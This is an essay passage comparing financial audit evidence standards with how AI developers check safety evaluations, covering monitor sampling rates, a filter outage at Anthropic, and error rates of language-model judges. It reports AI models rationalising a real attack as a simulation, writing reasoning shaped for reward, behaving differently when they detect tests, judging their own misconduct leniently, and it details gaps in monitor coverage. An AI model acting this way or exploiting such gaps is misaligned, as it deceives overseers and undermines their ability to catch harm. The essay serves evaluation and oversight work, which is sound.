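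The bill-paying agent is easy to check because it leaves a record outside its transcripts. If the test bank lists 9,410 payments and the transcripts contain 9,391, 19 payments are missing, and staff have to find them before they can rely much on the assistant's count. The same comparison would expose an agent that had deleted part of its own log, as long as the agent could not write to the bank's records.

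Other conclusions depend on text whose only source is the model. After models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, Casar's office asked Anthropic for evidence other than transcripts. In one incident, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A transcript can show this reasoning, but confirming what the model published requires a network log or the public software registry.

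Developers also change transcripts for legitimate reasons. Anthropic has a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, paraphrase many of the passages that Claude Fable 5 writes between uses of software tools, to make it harder for competitors to train on its models' output. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes this defence and a similar one that summarises the model's reasoning. An outside evaluator who used the ordinary product would therefore read a paraphrase in places. That hardly matters for counting payments, but it could matter a great deal for a finding like the cube puzzle, where the only sign of a made-up explanation was in the original reasoning.

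Even the original reasoning may have become less reliable during training. Anthropic found that its training process had accidentally let reasoning text influence models' rewards. A model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good. According to the company's estimates, quoted by thezvi, this affected 5.1 percent of training episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7 percent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 0.2 percent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all such leaks before it found more. An evaluator that reads reasoning text should at least be told which models the leaks affected and by how much.

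The same questions apply to outside reviewers, who also depend on what the developer gives them. METR based its review of Anthropic's February risk report partly on non-public material that the company supplied.

### The level of detail

Under the amended AS 1105, the relevance of evidence also depends on how finely the information is broken down. For instance, an auditor who checks the value of home loans using the value of the homes learns more from local house sales than from figures that combine houses with offices. The PCAOB does not prescribe a level of detail because the right level depends on the purpose of the test.

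Averages can hide the same kind of problem in a safety test. The 12 unauthorised payments in the invented case amount to 0.06 percent of sessions. If eight of them came from the 400 sessions in which the customer wrote in Spanish, the rate for those sessions would be 2 percent, more than thirty times the average. An executive who saw only the overall figure might still release the agent to customers who write in Spanish.

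Staff can discover this only if each record includes the customer's language. Before the tests start, they need to decide what to record, because an assistant that later receives only the transcripts may have to guess at details such as the agent's version or permissions.

### What the tool flags and what it leaves out

The amendments to AS 2301 cover what the PCAOB calls a test of details, in which an auditor examines particular items in an account, for example by checking the date, amount or contract terms of a sale. A tool may pick out hundreds of items that look unusual, and the auditor has to investigate whether they, alone or together, indicate errors in the accounts or a weakness in the company's controls.

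The auditor doesn't always have to investigate every item separately. If customers' payments differ from their invoices only because exchange rates moved, and the contracts allow for that, the auditor may be able to treat the differences as a group. Grouping unrelated items may be wrong. The auditor can ask managers for an explanation, but under existing standards, asking is not enough by itself.

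Staff in the invented case confirmed 12 of the 60 flags, and they should also be able to explain the other 48. If, say, 30 of those were payments that customers had approved with a casual "fine", which the assistant did not recognise as permission, staff could check those sessions as a group. They should not dismiss a flag as a fault in the test unless an engineer can show them the fault. The 12 confirmed cases may also share a cause, such as a permission check that fails when a bill arrives twice. If so, the company needs to repair that check, which may also have allowed other unauthorised payments that the assistant missed.

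AS 2301 also covers the items the auditor did not select. If there is a reasonable possibility that they contain an error large enough to matter, the auditor has to test for it. Several audit firms and other commenters asked for more guidance on tools that examine every item. Some asked whether the evidence would be sufficient if such a tool flagged nothing.

The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because the answer depends on the circumstances. Its example is the tool that compares invoices with shipments. Both come from the company's own records, so a manager who invented a sale could invent a matching shipment, and the tool would find nothing wrong. A result of zero flags is therefore only as reliable as those records, even when the tool has read all of them. The auditor may also need to examine some of the customers' orders and payments, which come from outside the company.

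Safety monitoring often covers only a fraction of what models do. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor at Anthropic reads 25 percent of the potentially consequential actions that models take through common coding tools. It reads 0.2 percent of most other internal traffic in which a model appears to use tools, and after further filtering, staff read about 50 cases a week. The report also states that the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent.

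At that rate, the monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reading any one exchange. If it samples exchanges independently, it has about a 1 in 10 chance of reading any part of an incident that lasts for 50 exchanges. According to Casar's office, the earliest incident in Anthropic's own tests went undetected for about three months. The company began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The lack of detected incidents before that search was weak evidence that none had happened.

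Reading more of the riskier traffic is sensible, and auditors choose their tests in a similar way, but leaving some traffic out entirely is dangerous. Anthropic's monitoring excludes some kinds of non-coding use, as well as steps in which the model does not use a tool. thezvi objects that a model could plan or persuade in those steps, and proposes giving every output at least a small random chance of review. That would also make it harder for a model to predict which outputs will go unreviewed.

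Some activity leaves no record to sample. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, and staff discovered the activity when one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that no monitoring record could confirm this. Before asking an assistant what the logs contain, someone has to find out which people, models and systems they cover.

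### One procedure for several purposes

Auditors may use one procedure for more than one purpose, but the amended AS 1105 requires them to achieve each objective. The PCAOB gives the example of a tool that analyses a company's purchases. The tool might show how much the company pays new suppliers, which helps the auditor decide where to look for problems. It might also match every payment to an approved order and an invoice, which tests whether the expenses are real. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence for the second purpose than for the first.

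Readers could mistake the assistant's 60 flags for a count of unsafe sessions. Staff had asked it to find sessions worth reading, so they would want it to include doubtful cases. The flags cover 0.3 percent of sessions, and the final report would be misleading if it gave that figure as the share that were unsafe. The 12 confirmed cases are also an incomplete count unless staff add an estimate from their random sample of the unflagged sessions.

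Several commenters objected that auditors cannot always foresee what a procedure will be useful for. The Board agreed and dropped wording that seemed to require auditors to plan every purpose in advance. It still expects them to document each purpose, and how they achieved it, clearly enough for an experienced auditor who did not work on the audit to follow. A safety team can likewise reuse old test results for a new purpose, as long as it documents that purpose and checks that the results are good enough for it.

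### Checking the tool as well as the records

Outside the United States, many auditors follow standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose counterpart to AS 1105 is ISA 500. In August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed revising ISA 500 and two related standards. The revised ISA 500 would include a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment and stricter requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. The board chose general principles, which it expects to stay current longer than rules for particular technologies. Comments are open until 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final standards. ISCA's *International News* (2026) reports that the board published the first of four guides to quality management for AI tools in November 2026.

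Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has looked more closely at how firms approve their tools. In June 2025 it published guidance on AI together with a review of the six largest audit firms. The guidance, *AI in audit* (2025), explains what auditors should document about an AI tool in each audit file and what the firm can keep centrally.

FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes how all six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended before they approved it. They might compare its output with the result they expected. The people who then used the tool on an audit were responsible for the completeness and accuracy of the data they put into it, though some firms' approval forms did not mention this. Only two firms listed a tool's limitations on the form. The firms acknowledged that their processes might not cover the particular risks of AI, and were planning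 changes.

None of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, and typically did so to manage software licences. A firm might therefore know that hundreds of teams used a tool but not whether it helped them find more errors. The FRC encouraged the firms to develop measures of the tools' effect on quality. Its findings rest mainly on what the firms told it in 2024, along with their documents and a small sample of tools, so practice may have improved since.

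The regulator has since issued guidance on generative AI and on AI agents. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the guidance covers the risks of deficient output, misuse of output, and a method that itself breaks auditing standards. Even a correct summary can do harm if someone treats it as proof of more than it supports. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* adds that firms and the individuals responsible remain accountable for audit quality.

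A developer can divide the work as the audit firms do. One team tests the evaluator and records its limits, and the people who use it on a particular model check the transcripts. To avoid the gap that the FRC found, the developer should also record which problems the evaluator caught, which ones it missed and how people found those, none of which can be learned from the number of transcripts it has read.

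### Eleven months without flags

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a failure that shows what these checks are for. The company runs filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

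According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. If a contractor had asked for help with a weapon, the filter would not have blocked the answer or flagged it for a reviewer. The log would have looked the same whether or not any dangerous conversations had taken place. The contractors' employers had vetted them, but Anthropic wrote that many of these firms had no screening that could have kept out someone seeking such help.

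An auditor would first have asked whether the records covered every way of reaching the models. They did not, and Anthropic has since said that its February risk report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. A simple comparison of server records with the filter's records could have exposed the gap without anyone reading a conversation. It would have shown many millions of exchanges on the platforms, none of which the filter had examined.

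Staff could also have tested the filter directly by sending a harmless message written to trigger it. The message would have gone through unblocked and left no entry in the log. They would have had to check both results, because the filter was meant to prevent harm and to provide evidence about attempts, and a filter can block a message without recording it.

The absence of flags should have aroused suspicion, because some contractors were assigned to try to get dangerous answers out of the models, and a working filter would have gone off regularly. Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. The original filters might not have flagged the same conversations, but they would almost certainly have flagged some if they had been working.

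That later review was possible because Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. Of the 1,197 conversations, 757 came from its own teams, 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

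This is much better evidence than the empty log, and it makes widespread misuse unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about a single careful attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job with one of the contractors' employers, and that a job testing the models for dangerous answers would have been enough. The attacker's conversations would then have looked like deliberate tests. The flagged conversations included 378 of this kind, so if the random 30 were drawn from them, any particular conversation had only an 8 percent chance of being included. Staff could reduce this uncertainty by comparing all 378 with the tasks the testers had received.

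Anthropic's conclusion also depends partly on most of the conversations being short. The company reasons that someone would need repeated help over weeks to get much closer to a biological weapon. thezvi disagrees, because a person who lacks only one piece of knowledge might get it in a single conversation. Sonnet 5 can't settle this disagreement by reading more transcripts, because the disagreement is about how people make weapons. There is separate uncertainty about how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous conversation, and only a test of its errors could reduce it.

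The company also raised its rating of the risk from known types of biological and chemical weapons in February from very low to low, and said that the discovery made other, similar failures more likely. Both conclusions seem right. Even if nobody misused the models, the company had published the "very low" rating without evidence about a route that 50,000 people could use.

The review would have been harder if the company had deleted the conversations. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and some customers have had agreements under which it keeps nothing. If a filter failed for eleven months on traffic with a 30-day limit, investigators could read only the last month. Customers have good reasons to want their data deleted, but a developer that deletes it needs to test the filter more often,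 because it cannot check the old conversations later.

### Where accounts and AI safety differ

Accounting rules define what counts as revenue or a debt, so two auditors reading the same contracts usually reach similar figures. AI safety has few such definitions. thezvi notes that no strict definition separates very low risk from low or medium risk. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to low, it wrote that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". The increase was a reasonable response to uncertainty, but another company with the same evidence could have left the rating unchanged without breaking any agreed rule.

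A test of what a model can do stops being informative once every new model passes it. This has happened to Anthropic's best tests of whether models can automate AI research. A reviewer could have complete, unaltered transcripts of such a test and still learn little about the newest model.

Auditors also work with a materiality threshold, an amount below which errors would not change an investor's decision. If the threshold for a company's accounts is a million dollars, a missing invoice for 400 dollars does not matter and the auditor can leave many small items untested. A developer could set a similar limit for small unauthorised payments, because it can add them up and refund them, but not for help with a biological weapon, where a single conversation in 133 million might matter.

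The duty to consider unexamined items is harder to meet in AI safety than in auditing. An auditor can often show that the untested invoices are too small to change the result. A safety team can't make this argument about rare and severe harms, so it must rely much more on how well its assistant finds them.

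## Measuring how often the assistant is wrong

A safety team that relies on an assistant to find rare harms needs to know how many it misses. The assistant cannot supply that figure itself, so people have to compare its answers with answers they have established independently, ideally before they use it on a model they are about to release.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

An evaluator model that flags transcripts can miss misconduct or flag something harmless. Its sensitivity is the share of real problems it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. The usefulness of the flags also depends on the base rate, the share of all transcripts that contain a real problem.

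Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts show misconduct, a base rate of 0.1 percent, and the evaluator has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. It would then produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in 12 is correct. A specificity of 99 percent still produces 999 false alarms because there are so many harmless transcripts. The flags are still useful because, at five minutes per transcript, people can read all 1,089 flagged transcripts in about 90 hours, while the full set would take more than 8,000.

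Overall accuracy is a poor summary of these results. The evaluator labels 99.0 percent of the transcripts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 99.9 percent correctly and miss every transcript that should be flagged. A developer should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, with the number of labelled cases used to calculate each.

### Cases with known answers

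The most direct way to measure the two rates is to have experts label a set of transcripts without seeing the evaluator's answers. At least two people should label each transcript independently, because their disagreements show how clear the question is. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people labeled 120 conversations between simulated customers and an AI agent that could change bookings and orders. They agreed in 84 percent of cases on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but in only 65 percent on whether it had followed the written policy. After they met to settle the criteria, agreement on policy rose to 74 percent, but their kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was still only 0.31. If experts differ this much, a figure for the evaluator's accuracy means little, and the team should first make the question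 more precise.

Errors are also hard to measure when misconduct is rare, because a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would contain about one case. Staff can learn about false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts, but to learn about misses they have to read the unflagged ones, and only 10 of those 98,911 are misses. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one miss, they would have to read about 25,600 unflagged transcripts chosen at random, which would take one person about a year. That sample is 26 percent of the unflagged transcripts, so each miss has a 74 percent chance of being left out, and the chance that all ten are left out is 0.74 to the tenth power, or 5 percent.

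A smaller sample provides much weaker evidence than people might expect. If staff read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found no misses, there could still be nearly 100 among all the unflagged transcripts, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 90 confirmed cases, that many misses would put the evaluator's sensitivity below 50 percent.

Facts from outside the transcripts can reduce the number of transcripts staff need to search. For the bill-paying agent, the test bank recorded 9,410 payments across 20,000 sessions, so more than half of the sessions contained no payment. Staff looking for unauthorised payments can sample only the sessions with payments. They should still read a few of the sessions without payments, in case the agent caused some other kind of harm.

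Planting cases takes even less staff time. Staff take transcripts they know contain misconduct, from past incidents or written for the purpose, and mix them unmarked into the evaluator's normal work. If the evaluator flags 90 out of 100, its sensitivity to such cases is probably between 83 and 94 percent. A person can check 100 planted transcripts in a little over eight hours, plus the time to write them, but would have to read all 100,000 ordinary ones to collect as many natural cases. The set must not be too small, because an evaluator that misses one case in ten has a 4 percent chance of catching all 30 in a set of 30.

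Planted cases only test for misconduct that somebody thought of. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) make this point about software testing in *Auditing the Audit*: engineers who insert faults on purpose must already know which faults to insert. Invented misconduct may also be more obvious than real misconduct, and a hundred variations on one lie are closer to one test than to a hundred. Planted cases also don't show how common misconduct is or how often the evaluator raises false alarms. Measuring false alarms requires harmless transcripts in the labelled set, including some that look suspicious. A team therefore needs planted cases to measure sensitivity to known problems, and a random sample of unflagged transcripts to have a chance of finding unknown ones.

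Teams can also collect the right labels but calculate error rates with the wrong denominator. Two safety experts checked an automated judge's verdicts on 270 responses for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025). They found 26 missed violations and 10 false alarms. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6 percent and concludes that the judge misses one violation in ten, but 9.6 percent is 26 divided by all 270 responses. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 of the responses were violations, so the judge missed about 13 percent of them. It also wrongly flagged about 13 percent of the harmless responses, not the reported 3.7 percent. That false alarm rate may be tolerable in a test where most responses are violations, but it would mean about 13,000 false alarms among the 100,000 transcripts above.

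### Correcting the flagged rate

A team may want to estimate how common a problem is without reading every flag. The raw flagged rate is misleading because it adds false alarms and leaves out misses:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

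Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. In the example, the flagged rate is 1.089 percent, so the numerator is 0.01089 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.00089. Dividing by the denominator, 0.89, gives the correct rate, 0.1 percent.

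The formula gives an accurate estimate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If the team wrongly takes specificity to be 99.5 percent, the same data give an estimate of about 0.66 percent, more than six times the true rate, and at 98.5 percent the estimate falls below zero. Half a percentage point matters this much because nearly all the flags are false alarms, so a small error in their expected number is large compared with the 100 real cases.

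Few teams could measure specificity that precisely. Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the margin of error. With 1,000 labelled harmless transcripts, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points either side of the 0.1 percent estimate, so the team could not tell whether misconduct was absent or several times as common as estimated. The correction is much more useful when the problem is common. Suppose a judge with a specificity of 70 percent and a sensitivity of 90 percent flags half of a very large test set. The corrected rate is 33 percent, and with 200 labelled cases, half of them real problems, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

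Lee and colleagues also asked whether it would be better to skip the judge and use the human labels on a random sample of the test. They examined seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so. Their criterion also favours human labels by a wide margin in the misconduct example, although 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would contain only about one case of misconduct.

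For rare and serious problems, it is better to read all the flags. The team can then discard the false alarms and needs only the assistant's sensitivity to estimate the total. For example, if the team confirms 90 cases and the sensitivity is 90 percent, the estimate is 90 divided by 0.9, or 100. Staff testing the bill-paying agent confirmed 12 unauthorised payments. If the assistant's sensitivity on planted cases is 80 percent, the better estimate is 15, and the forecast for a million uses a month rises from 600 such payments to 750. This still assumes that the assistant finds natural cases as easily as planted ones.

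Error rates measured on one target model may also be wrong for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using the same error rates for two models can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose model A misbehaves in 1 percent of transcripts and model B in 0.5 percent, but B's writing style causes twice as many false alarms, so that specificity is 99 percent for A and 98 percent for B. With a sensitivity of 90 percent for both, the evaluator flags 1.89 percent of A's transcripts and 2.44 percent of B's. If the team uses A's error rates for both, the corrected figures are 1 percent for A and 1.6 percent for B, and the safer model looks worse. Unless somebody has checked that the evaluator's error rates are similar for both models, the team can't rule out that its errors have distorted the comparison.

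Even an accurate error rate applies only to the transcripts tested. Palia, Gully and Brooks of Microsoft point out in *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) that testers often design scenarios to provoke failures. One confirmed failure in such a test is a good reason to fix something, but the failure rate doesn't predict how often customers will encounter one.

### How accurate language models have been as safety graders

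Results from recent studies vary widely depending on what the models had to judge. The most worrying results concern agents that take actions, which are also the closest to the bill-paying case.

Im ran 2,160 customer-service conversations with agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge each transcript. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2 percent of cases. Human labels, weighted to represent the full set, imply that the agents mishandled about 43 percent of conversations, and the judge passed more than nine in ten of those. The judge matched the human labels 58 percent of the time, while approving every conversation would have matched them 57 percent of the time.

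In 11 of the 120 labelled conversations, the agent made a database change that policy did not allow, such as cancelling a booking it should have refused to cancel. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, with or without the policy document in its instructions, and passed 10 when it received the full transcript instead of a shortened one. The strongest judge model in the study passed 6. With the policy document, that model caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

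A simple rule with no language model did better. It compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether a change happened. It caught all 11 cases, but it was almost guaranteed to, because an unexpected change was part of how Im defined them. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which the labellers thought the agent's decision to make or withhold a change was wrong. The rule caught 24 of them, while versions of the GPT-4.1-mini judge caught 6 to 9. However, the rule approves an expected payment of the wrong amount, and someone has to specify for each task whether a change should occur. The study also had only two labellers, Im and a colleague. Even so, a developer should use this kind of check wherever the agent's actions leave a record, and keep the language model for what the record does not show.

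Government institutes from several countries found the same leniency in a joint exercise on fraud and leaks of private information. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two judge models assessed two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Both judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter than the annotators. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In another, a judge noted that the agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded its response as an outright refusal. The annotators sometimes disagreed among themselves about borderline tasks, so not every discrepancy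 was the judge's mistake.

The pattern also appears in medicine. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judge models' ratings with clinicians' ratings of 50 responses to questions that left out important facts. GPT-5.5 accepted 16 responses that clinicians considered inappropriate and rejected one that they accepted. The figures were 16 and 3 for Claude Opus, 12 and 3 for Gemini, and 10 and 4 for Grok. In a safety test, wrongly accepting a response is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because people usually review only the responses that the evaluator flags.

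The errors were in the opposite direction in a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety judges with 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did only slightly better. These judges were fairly old and small, and the human labels covered only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the result describes hard cases and gives no overall miss rate.

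The paper also explains how false alarms can make an attack look successful. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at the same request and counts as a success if the judge flags any response. If a judge wrongly flagged one response in a thousand, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a "success" against a model that never gave a harmful answer. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

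Other studies are much more favourable. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade answers on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. The models agreed with two people who had not seen their grades about as well as those people agreed with each other, with kappa values between 0.78 and 0.82. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses. A model may refuse most often when a response is dangerous, so leaving out refusals could overstate its accuracy.

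In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed whether agents' responses were safe and disagreed with human judges on at most 2 of 40 cases for each model. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (2026), a study for local government, found that a judge model's ratings matched people's on most quality and safety questions, with the clear exception of whether an answer was concise.

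Newer judges may explain part of the difference, but the task matters too. A judge can do about as well as a person when it grades a short answer against a precise rubric. It does much worse when it has to detect an unauthorised action in a long, polite conversation. High agreement on the first task is no evidence of skill at the second, so a developer needs to validate its judge on the task it will perform.

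### What agreement between judges does not prove

Asking several models and trusting them when they agree is a cheaper alternative to expert labels. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues tested this for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). They had six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, judge GPT-4o-mini's answers to about 350 requests. Most of the requests concerned financial and other regulated advice or automated decisions about people, and the rest involved more obvious harms such as violence.

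The judges agreed 74 percent of the time in English on whether an answer to the first group was safe. But judges who call nearly everything safe will often agree by chance. Two judges who each label 95 percent of answers safe at random would agree on more than 90 percent. After correction for chance, the six models' agreement was −0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for violence and similar harms. The judges disagreed partly because they defined "safe" differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, a standard the other judges did not apply.

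The judges were also sensitive to wording. The researchers rewrote the answers in ten ways, such as more formally or with the verdict first, while trying to keep the meaning. Each judge repeated its safety verdict between 78 and 99 percent of the time, but after correcting for chance, consistency ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. Translation had similar effects. Gemini marked the Hindi version of one answer as unsafe because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original as safe even though it lacked the same warnings. A team can run this check without expert labels by paraphrasing transcripts and counting how often the verdict changes. It should also vary the evaluator's instructions in the same way.

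Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no expert labels, so their results show inconsistency but not which judge was right. If two judges contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, at least one must be wrong by any single standard, but both may be wrong even when they agree. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous about some kinds of harmful request and still failed to match the human labels, possibly because they miss the same things. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* found the same limit with four judges, which were all too lenient.

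A single judge that gives the same answer every time offers no more assurance, as GPT-4.1-mini's 98.2 percent shows. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against evaluating judges with reliability statistics from school examinations, because these partly reflect which answers the judge scored. A team needs expert labels or varied instructions to learn about the judge itself. Disagreement between judges is still an inexpensive way to choose which transcripts people should read first.

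### Errors in the test software

An evaluator can also look better or worse than it is because of faults in the program that feeds it transcripts and counts its answers. Li and colleagues examined their own checks of five well-known safety benchmarks on two small open models, in which they had slightly changed the test questions to see whether the scores stayed stable. On two benchmarks, one of the changes never reached the scoring code, so the model answered the original question every time and the scores would have looked perfectly stable.

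In another test, the program could read only 44 percent of one model's answers, and it counted the rest as wrong. The team also introduced a new fault while repairing an old one, and noticed it only by inspecting the raw output. None of the team's ten combinations of model and benchmark could qualify as confirmed evidence, because the team had not yet implemented two of the six checks it required. This result therefore doesn't show how often other audits fail.

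These faults don't show up in the final numbers, which makes them more dangerous than a crash. Before trusting a validation, someone should compare, for a few cases, the exact text the evaluator received, its full answer and the label the program recorded. Unreadable answers and refusals need a separate category, because counting them as "not flagged" makes the target model look safer.

### When a validation expires

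Error rates measured for one version of the evaluator, with one set of instructions, are no longer valid when either changes. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls for evaluations that fix the model version. It also reviews evidence that test questions leak into training data, so a developer should keep some labelled cases unpublished and out of its training data. Otherwise, a new evaluator may do well on them because it has already seen the answers.

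A developer also needs new labels for a new kind of target model. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether judge models could replace a human marker of German legal answers, which required a score of at least 0.5. Against one expert's marks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on answers written by people and 0.00 on answers from language models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy on plain harmful requests ranged from 45 percent with Llama 3.1 8B as the target to 58 percent with a larger Gemma model. If a developer's next agent writes longer transcripts, uses new tools or works in another language, the developer should assume the old error rates no longer hold until a fresh sample confirms them. The same applies if the developer has trained the agent on the evaluator's grades, since the agent may have learned to produce whatever the evaluator accepts.

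Palia and colleagues recommend naming such triggers when the decision is made, so that the approval lapses when one occurs. This is sensible because nobody then has to argue for a new validation in the week before a release.

The hardest case is a target that behaves differently when it is being tested. In the joint exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, at least two English transcripts from one agent and five from the other suggested that the agent had recognised a simulation. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while describing the task as an exercise. If an agent behaves well because it has noticed a test, an evaluator can label every transcript correctly and the team will still underestimate how often the agent misbehaves in real use. The evaluator's sensitivity may also differ in real use, because the misconduct may look unlike anything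 in the labelled set. More labels from the same test cannot reveal either problem, so the team needs to measure the evaluator's errors again on some transcripts from real use, where customers' privacy allows it.

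## Choosing an evaluator when it resembles the model it judges

Labelled transcripts can show how often an evaluator is wrong, but not whether a second evaluator would catch its mistakes, which depends on how similar the two are. An evaluator's similarity to the model it judges matters too. Developers often use one of their own models to judge another, and models from one family share a developer and much of their training, so they may have learned the same mistakes. Two models have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

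### Three loops that hide errors

The simplest case of circular evaluation is a model grading another model from its own family. Suppose a developer has trained all its models to treat permission to pay one electricity bill as permission to pay every later bill from the same company. The bill-paying agent pays the next bill without asking. The evaluator reads the transcript, applies the same rule and records an authorised payment. Because it raises no flag, nobody reviews the session. The evaluator would make the same mistake about any developer's agent, so the error is not favouritism towards its own family.

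Models are particularly poor judges of their own conduct. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models reported their own misbehaviour and rated its severity. A separate judge model rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high severity, but the models had rated 474 of those as low. The models were reasonably good at naming the type of misbehaviour, so they mostly recognised what they had done but misjudged its severity. The judge may have been too strict, but that could hardly explain disagreement on 99 percent of these cases. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models also judge an action more leniently when the context implies that they took it. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful computer actions.

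Another loop forms when developers use each generation of models to vet the next. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts from Opus 4.5 and then score each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Later, Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's transcripts, and Opus 4.8 summarised Opus 5's. If the older model doesn't detect a concerning behaviour, its summary leaves it out and the scoring step cannot recover it. Developers then have no reason to train the behaviour out, so the new model may keep it and then vet its own successor.

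Gradual changes are also hard to notice in this loop. If each new evaluator flags 95 percent of what its predecessor would have flagged, the fifth replacement flags about 77 percent of what the original would have. The rate of misconduct would then appear to have fallen by more than a fifth, even if it had stayed the same.

In the third loop, developers adjust a model until the evaluator approves it, which can happen even if the evaluator doesn't resemble the model. Suppose an agent has 100 bad habits and the evaluator can recognise 90 of them. If staff fix every habit it flags and retest until the flags stop, the other ten remain. The evaluator's sensitivity has then fallen from 90 percent on the original agent to zero on the one they are about to release. Choosing among versions can have a similar effect without any repairs. If the evaluator has a 10 percent chance of passing each unsafe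 version, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe versions passes is 65 percent.

Ulurmak and Kurban relate such failures to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They caution that a suspicious pattern alone does not prove this has happened. A falling flag rate may mean that the agent has really improved. To find out, the developer needs evidence that it did not use to make the adjustments.

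An evaluator might also favour a related model on purpose, which is a further reason to seek evidence from outside the loop.

### The arithmetic of a second judge

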